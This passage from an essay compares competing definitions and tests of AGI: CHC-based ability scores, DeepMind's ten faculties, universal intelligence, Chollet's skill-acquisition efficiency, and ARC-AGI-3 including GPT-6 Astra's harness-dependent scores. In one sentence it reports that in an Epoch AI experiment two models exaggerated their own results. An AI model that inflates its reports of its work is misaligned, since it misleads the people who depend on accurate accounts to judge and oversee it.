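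The coherence score also rewards progress differently from the arithmetic mean. Fourati considered a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differed only in scoring 30 per cent on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but by Fourati's formula its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 55. A developer could therefore raise the mean by improving any ability, but would have to improve memory to raise the coherence score.

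Fourati supported the measure by observing that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent was closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than 58 per cent was. This is weak evidence, because two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing, and later results have weakened it further. GPT-6 scores 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but Forrester reports that Astra, the version it tested, still keeps nothing it learns after a session. If a tester gave Astra no points for memory storage, its coherence score would stay low however well it solved puzzles.

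A better argument for the measure is that human abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so this dependence is evidently weaker in machines.

A single missing ability does not always cancel the others. Someone with severe amnesia may still be able to talk, calculate and give good advice, so an intelligence score of zero would be odd. But that person would struggle in most jobs, and an average score of 90 would not show this. The better formula therefore depends on what the score is for. An arithmetic mean fairly summarizes how many of the tests a system can pass, while a stricter mean is closer to what an employer needs to know about a job that uses all ten abilities.

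Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a total score of 90 but no memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Publishing the profile does not remove every arbitrary choice. McGrew's list of 16 abilities combines long-term storage and retrieval into one, but Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, score them separately. If they had averaged the two and given equal weight to the nine resulting abilities, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would have been 61. Its geometric mean would have been 54 instead of 0, because no ability would have had a score of zero.

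### Memory and learning after release

A language model learns during training, when a computer adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. The developer normally doesn't change the weights after release. Whatever a user types goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. A model can learn a new rule from that text and apply it immediately, but it loses the rule once the text is gone. Continual learning would mean acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills after release.

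Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for long-term memory storage among three kinds of memory. Four points are for associations, such as remembering a user's preferences and applying them without a reminder. Three are for the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact details, such as the items on a shopping list. All the tests involve a delay, because anything still in the context window counts as working memory.

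Developers have three main ways to make up for the missing memory. They can enlarge the context window, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over weeks. They can let the model search a store of documents or notes. Or they can change the model's weights as it gains experience, perhaps through a small add-on that leaves most of the model unchanged. Changing the weights is closest to human learning, but new training can damage what the model has already learned.

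Hendrycks and colleagues call the first two "capability contortions" because a strength covers for a weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses, so they would give credit for notes that worked.

If an editor corrects an assistant's use of the house style every day for a month, a good human assistant will stop making those mistakes and start to guess the rule in cases nobody has mentioned. An AI with a file of notes can look up each correction, but it has to find the right note and may fail to see the general rule. If it handled the new cases as well as the human, it would be hard to explain why the notes should not count as memory. The tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also measure results, since a system could pass by recalling yesterday's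 address from a file.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own, which suggests how much a model's memory can depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so much of the apparent lack of skill came from the model losing access to its earlier reasoning.

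But these results concern memory within a single run, and Forrester conceded that "the learning dies with the run". A person who spent a day on such games would be better at them the next morning. By that standard, Astra learned well in the short term but had no lasting memory of its own in September 2026.

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining gaps will be to close. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering will be enough to close most of them. Adam Khoja, also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, has estimated a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. The essay *Continual Learning*, by contrast, cites the score of zero for memory storage and argues that the lack of progress makes AGI's arrival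 impossible to predict.

The published scores do not show when memory will improve, because the total more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Even a system with a total of 95 might still have weak memory, since it could reach that total with only half the points for memory storage.

### Google DeepMind's grid and its ten faculties

In "Levels of AGI", Google DeepMind's 2023 grid of performance and generality, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the general column, at the "emerging" level. The grid is easy to misread because it uses the same level names for narrow and general systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* incorrectly reports that Morris and colleagues considered the models of the time "competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level.

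The grid is difficult to use in practice because Morris and colleagues did not supply the tasks. Burnell and colleagues took up this problem in March 2026 by listing ten cognitive faculties to test. They drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores, so their list is not simply a version of CHC theory.

Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation covers any output, including speech, computer commands and robot movements. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as whether one is sure of an answer or guessing. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning ahead or suppressing a habit that does not suit the situation. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building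 blocks.

Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory, although they admit that the two may be hard to separate in tests. A system that can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction has a learning problem. If it takes in the correction but loses it a week later, it has a memory problem. They also count forgetting as an ability, since a system that never discards an out-of-date address may send a parcel to the wrong house.

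Their procedure for measuring a system has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Testers give it many unpublished, independently checked tasks for each faculty, in various formats and at various levels of difficulty.
2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed. They report ten percentages, with a margin of uncertainty for each, and do not combine them.

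The second stage addresses Burnell and colleagues' criticism that earlier work, including *A Definition of AGI*, lacks robust comparisons with people. For example, a system's score of 60 per cent on a set of rhythm tasks is good if the median adult scored 55 per cent, but a tester cannot judge the score without that comparison.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

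The middle profile is much more demanding than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would meet the standard, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Most people therefore have a "significant weakness" by this standard. The profile can still be useful, but a system that falls below the median on one faculty could be as capable overall as an ordinary adult.

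The framework's main limitation is that nobody has yet used it to produce a full profile of a real system. The three profiles Burnell and colleagues drew are hypothetical, and they found large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Humanity's First Exam, announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), tests how reliably models answer easy questions and does not fill most of these gaps.

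### The three lists compared

The lists differ partly in how they classify the same skill. Hendrycks and colleagues treat working memory as a separate ability, while Burnell and colleagues count it as an executive function. The lists also differ in what they require AGI to be able to do.

| Skill | McKinsey (2020) | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and hearing | Sensory perception | Visual processing and auditory processing | Perception |
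| Touch | Under fine motor skills, if at all | Excluded | Mentioned but not included in detail |
| Controlling a body | Fine motor skills | Excluded | Under generation |
| Finding one's way | Navigation | Spatial memory, under working memory | Under memory and problem solving |
| Using language | Natural language understanding | Reading and writing | Under perception and generation |
| Knowing facts | Common sense, under language | General knowledge | Under memory |
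| Mathematics | Not listed | Mathematical ability | Under reasoning and problem solving |
| Solving new problems | Problem solving | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning and problem solving |
| Planning | Under navigation and problem solving | Under on-the-spot reasoning | Under executive functions |
| Holding information in mind | Not listed | Working memory | Under executive functions |
| Remembering over time | Not listed | Long-term memory storage and retrieval | Memory |
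| Learning new things | In the definition but not the list | Mostly under long-term memory storage | Learning |
| Directing attention | Not listed | Not scored separately | Attention |
| Knowing one's own limits | Not listed | Avoiding invented facts, under retrieval | Metacognition |
| Creativity | Creativity | Fluency of ideas, under retrieval | Related skills under other faculties |
| Dealing with people | Social and emotional engagement | Under knowledge, vision and reasoning | Social cognition |
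| Speed | Not listed | Speed | To be measured separately |

The lists overlap most on perception, language and problem solving, and least on skills that usually go unnoticed in healthy adults, such as remembering what happened yesterday or directing attention. McKinsey left those skills out, whereas psychologists include them because people can lose them through injury or illness.

Whether a skill has its own heading can affect a system's score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed but do not call it a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left speed out of their list of abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 54 points out of 90, or 60 per cent. Social skills have no separate score in *A Definition of AGI*, so a system that dealt badly with people would lose only a few points across several abilities.

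Burnell and colleagues left creativity out because they doubted that anyone could measure it objectively. Judges have to decide whether a new idea is good, and the newer it is, the less they have to compare it with. Testers can still measure related skills, such as producing many different ideas, and Hendrycks and colleagues do so with the question about uses for a pencil. But someone who does well on that question may never have an original idea about anything important.

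### Using human tests on machines

Psychologists validated their tests on people, and a test may not measure the same thing in a machine. In a common test of short-term memory, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. The result is useful because people who remember more digits also tend to be better at other tasks, such as mental arithmetic. A language model can repeat a far longer string because the digits are all in its context window, but an examiner can infer little about its arithmetic from that.

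Brooks made a similar point about calculus exams, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) develops it with evidence from language models. Before using a test to compare families of models, researchers need to show that the questions keep the same meaning across them. The paper reports that ranking models by their results on human psychological questionnaires did not predict how they ranked by behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This shows that a test can work on people and still fail on machines. It is not direct evidence about tests of reasoning or memory, because the questionnaires measured attitudes, where a model can simply give the approved answer.

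The list of abilities may also not suit machines. CHC theory groups abilities by how scores vary among people, and scores may vary among models for different reasons. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests in 2024, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite their work as evidence that many AI abilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. Scores for two abilities might therefore rise together across models only because a larger training run improves both. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls the 591 models "nominally distinct", which hints that many may be closely related. Researchers who built a theory of machine abilities from scratch might well group those abilities differently.

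Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial replies. They recommend rewording questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. They specify tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so testers can switch to better tests as they appear. They also prefer simple tests of separate abilities, because a system can often complete a complicated task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. These precautions make cheating harder, but they do not show that a score earned without cheating means the same for a model as for a person.

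Burnell and colleagues concede more. They expect that some parts of human cognition will not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities with no human equivalent. Language models, for example, already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and want further studies of whether a weakness in each faculty leads to failures in real work. They also insist that anyone deploying a system should test it on the job itself. This is a better reply because it describes how to check whether the tests are any good, but those studies have not yet been done.

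How serious the objection is depends on what someone concludes from a score. "GPT-5 could not recall a story the next day" describes what happened, and its truth does not depend on any theory of memory. "GPT-5 lacks long-term memory" is a claim about an underlying ability, which needs evidence from several different tests. "GPT-5 would make a poor assistant" is a prediction about work, which a tester would have to check by giving GPT-5 an assistant's work, with whatever notes and software it would normally have.

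## Definitions based on the ability to learn and adapt

Several researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles things it has not encountered before. They think that tests of a machine's existing abilities show little about this, as is true of similar tests for people. For example, suppose two people get the same mark in a French exam, but one has lived in Paris for ten years and the other started learning last month. The mark measures how good their French is, but it is a poor guide to how quickly either of them would learn Finnish.

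### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine or animal, however unlike a human. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this definition as a formula.

In their setup, each time an agent acts, the environment sends back an observation and a number called a reward. The agent has to infer its goal from the rewards, as a dog does from treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and may change the guess.

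The formula adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as chess or the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
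- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for expecting simple patterns, so they gave simple environments more weight.

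In a toy case, the sum covers only two environments. A specialist gets full reward in the simpler one and none in the other, while a generalist gets 0.8 in both.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist adds | Generalist adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.03125 × 0 = 0 | 0.03125 × 0.8 = 0.025 |
| **Total** | | | **0.25** | **0.225** |

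The specialist scores higher than the generalist, which is a strange result for a measure of generality. Environment A has eight times the weight of environment B, so the generalist would need to score about 0.89 in both to match the specialist. The full formula covers infinitely many environments, and a specialist in something complicated scores very badly. Legg and Hutter give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which can do nothing but play chess. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a tiny weight. By their measure, a simple program that records which of its actions led to rewards and mostly repeats them is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

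The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose one, which they call the reference machine. Suppose environment A takes 5 bits to describe in another language and environment B takes 2. The specialist's total drops to about 0.03 while the generalist's stays at 0.225, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but even 10 extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

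Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and had no elegant solution, but they suggested using only very simple reference machines. They expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Bennett (2025) is much more critical in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, pointing out that any agent can get the best possible score with a suitable reference machine.

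Nobody can calculate the exact score, because doing so requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. One would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. They noted that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although no one can check for every pattern.

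A practical test could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate because it also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) addressed the need for such a test because the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) noted that the formula still works with a smaller set of environments. Agents are easier to test on a smaller set, but someone has to choose it, and the formula was appealing largely because it avoided that choice.

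Universal intelligence has no threshold for AGI and can't practically be used to assess any current model. Legg and Hutter thought even humans might score no higher on it than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

### Adapting with limited knowledge and resources

Legg and Hutter put no limit on how much computing an agent may use. They would call a machine intelligent even if it looked up every answer in an impossibly large table. The AI researcher Pei Wang regards limits as essential. By his definition, intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings although it has "insufficient knowledge and resources".

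A doctor in an emergency ward works under these conditions. She has to treat a patient before all the test results are in, without time to consider every possible disease, and another patient may arrive at any moment. She uses what she has learned from earlier cases and changes her mind if the patient gets worse. Wang built a program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System on the same assumption. Bennett describes how it draws conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and revises them as new information comes in.

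*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) credits Wang's approach with separating intelligence from stored competence and brute force. A search engine recalls more facts than any person, but that is not a sign of general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter thought that the mention of limited resources in an earlier version of Wang's definition was either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the condition adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

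The rat is a good objection to scoring intelligence per gram of brain, which Wang's definition does not do. That definition requires a system to cope when it cannot consider everything, and the rat could meet this requirement as well as a person. The look-up table would fail because it could not answer any question that was not in it. Since no table could hold every question, Wang's condition seems the better guide to real machines.

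Wang's definition is hard to use as a test because it does not specify how much adaptation is enough. Current language models partly meet it because they adapt to new information during a task but normally keep none of it afterwards.

Bennett builds on Wang's idea by defining AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must be able to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. Bennett also considers how much data and energy a system needs to adapt.

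Current systems have not clearly met this demanding standard. Models have helped to prove famous theorems, but in Epoch AI's experiment two models failed to match a method that human researchers had invented, and then exaggerated their own results.

Bennett's rule for comparing systems also leaves some pairs unranked. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. A model may, for example, prove theorems that a scientist cannot but fail at laboratory work that the scientist finds easy, so neither can do everything the other can.

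Bennett's more useful point is that a program has no intelligence by itself, because its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its environment, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. He compares the program to a mind and the hardware to a body. Anyone who reports a score for a model alone leaves out part of what produced the score.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

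In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, explained why skill at chess shows a general ability to learn in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have that ability, whereas a program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its designers had learned little about anything except chess, although people had once assumed that such a machine would need planning, learning and much else that people use to play.

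Chollet argued that developers can produce skill by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying enormous amounts of experience. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. More training would have improved its play but not its ability to learn other things.

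He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. In outline, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over a set of tasks of [value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how far the task goes beyond what the system started with and practised. Priors are how much relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is how much it received while learning. The full version also allows for the different courses of training the system might go through, weighting each by its probability.

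Suppose two systems learn a card game equally well, and value × skill × difficulty comes to 0.6 for both. Each starts with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The second needs experience of 1.0, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. Both would get the same score on an ordinary test, but by Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent.

The formula has some of the weaknesses of universal intelligence. Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Bennett thinks both definitions are wrong to treat intelligence as a property of software. Chollet wanted a definition that would help researchers design better tests, and he did not claim that his was the only correct one.

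The ordinary idea of intelligence also covers more than learning quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. An elderly judge may be slow to learn a new computer system yet decide a difficult case much better than a quick student would. An employer choosing a judge would want skill, however much training it had taken to acquire.

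### From the definition to the ARC puzzles

If developers can buy skill, a fair test has to make the purchase useless. Chollet concluded that the tasks must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, and that the test must give everyone the same small amount of experience. It should also require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon afterwards. For this he relied on a theory from psychology called Core Knowledge, which covers four areas:

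- Objects hold together, continue to exist and do not pass through each other.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be counted, compared and added.
- Space has basic properties such as distance, direction, inside and outside.

Words and arrows are excluded because people have to learn what they mean.

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

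ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. Language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People took about five minutes on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the original.

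Developers then seem to have found a way to train models specifically for these puzzles too. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, such as 3 to green, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This suggests that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised its score.

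### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, intended to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The player has to experiment, notice what changes, guess the aim and plan how to achieve it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

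The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. They also used automatic checks to ensure that random button-pressing would almost never win a level after the first.

There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

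ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They had no training and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means at least two out of ten people solved each one, not that an ordinary person could solve them all. Many of the games were easier, with six or more people completing them.

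**The scoring.** Completing a level is not enough for full marks. ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes and compares them with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that takes 10 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 100 per cent. If it takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. At 100 it would score 1 per cent, but ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, which limits the cost. A system can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, up to a cap, but this cannot make up for levels it fails to finish.

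Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47 per cent. The overall score is the average across all games.

ARC Prize counts actions to measure experience, the part of Chollet's formula that most benchmarks do not measure. A system that tries everything until something works will use many actions and score badly. However, a model can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

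The scores at release were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 per cent, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort and ran every test with two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
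|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, Astra had only its own notes to rely on from one move to the next. It took good notes, using a compact shorthand it had invented for where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. But if it left out something important, it had to work that out again.

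The Provider Adapter, OpenAI's harness, also keeps Astra's reasoning and condenses long histories to fit in the context window. This made Astra faster, cheaper and more successful. In games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the adapter.

The 99.9 per cent is the best of six results, but even the worst was 96.7 per cent. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

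The standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

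The 99.9 per cent score instead measures how well Astra can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. It is also the better score for comparing Astra with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness, and it now publishes both results.

ARC Prize had earlier refused, with good reason, to use special harnesses for its official scores. Outside researchers had built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied part of the solution themselves. This objection hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, a general tool that any developer can use and that contains no strategy for the games.

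With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it reflects the typical successful player, who is harder to beat than the typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

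Astra was less economical in other ways. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Bennett, who counts energy as well as data, could accept that Astra learned these games from less experience than people did and still consider people far more efficient.

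Chollet's formula divides by everything the system knew beforehand plus everything it experienced, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only what happens during the game. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, some of its skill would come from that training rather than from learning during the test. Using new, private games reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People bring experience too, and someone who has played video games for years probably has an advantage.

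### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When it launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. It stood by this after Astra's result, while others were announcing that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

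The ARC games cover only a small part of what people can learn. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Someone learning to run a restaurant has none of these advantages. Customers change their minds, suppliers are unreliable, and it may take a year to find out whether a decision was right. A system might learn every ARC game in minutes and still learn to run a restaurant slowly or not at all.

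ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and it replaces them as AI improves. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Its definition of AGI has stayed the same while the tests have changed, though critics may see the new tests as unfairly changing the standard. The drawback is that a low score counts against a claim of AGI, but a high score only leads ARC Prize to look for a harder test. It has not specified what evidence would show that no gap remains.

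### Is any intelligence general?

Some researchers reject the goal of general intelligence because they think neither people nor machines can achieve it. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It proves that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across all possible problems. Similar results apply to learning.

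Suppose, for example, that a lamp is either on or off each day, and it has been on for two days. One forecaster predicts that it will stay on, and another predicts that it will go off. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the lamp will be on in half of the cases, whatever happened before, so neither forecaster can do better than chance. The first does better only if lamps tend to stay as they are, and the second does better if they tend to alternate.

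Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use the theorem in a wider attack on the idea of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence seems general only because people cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one.

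They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more, so specialists will outperform it. They therefore doubt that one AI should both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call such a system general and do not want human performance to be the standard.

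The theorem is a weaker objection than it seems, because it depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely. Most of those problems have no pattern, like a lamp that goes on and off at random. Real problems share a lot of structure. Objects stay where people put them, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works for money and for bricks. A learner that assumes such regularities can do well on a wide range of real problems, and its failures on patternless problems don't matter because nobody needs to solve them.

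Legg and Hutter had already answered the theorem in this way, because their formula gives simpler environments more weight. Chollet also notes that the problems of this universe are not an even sample of all conceivable ones. He agrees, however, that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods when asked for the longest route. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest but could not survive on Venus.

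Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk made a bolder reply to the argument that people are not general. They accused its supporters of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and held that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but this does not affect the usual definition of AGI, which requires only about as much breadth as people have.

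*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a way to settle much of the argument. It shows that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Evidence can support or refute the claim that a system is general over the work of an office on a given budget, but not the claim that it is simply "general". Even a precise claim may be fragile, because a small change in the mix of tasks can expose a failure.

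The argument from limited resources does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem, so it needs a separate answer. When tasks share structure, learning one can make another easier, so they do not simply compete for energy. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, needs less time to learn Italian. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help in this way, but add that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. How far one system should specialise is therefore a practical question, and the answer may well differ between tasks such as protein folding and laundry.

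Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but SAI has a similar problem, since confirming that a system can learn to beat humans at *any* human task would also require such a list. Their measure, speed, also needs a unit. Astra learned ARC games faster than people when speed is measured in actions, but the result might be different if it were measured in energy or money. They also include tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have "utility", which they leave others to define.

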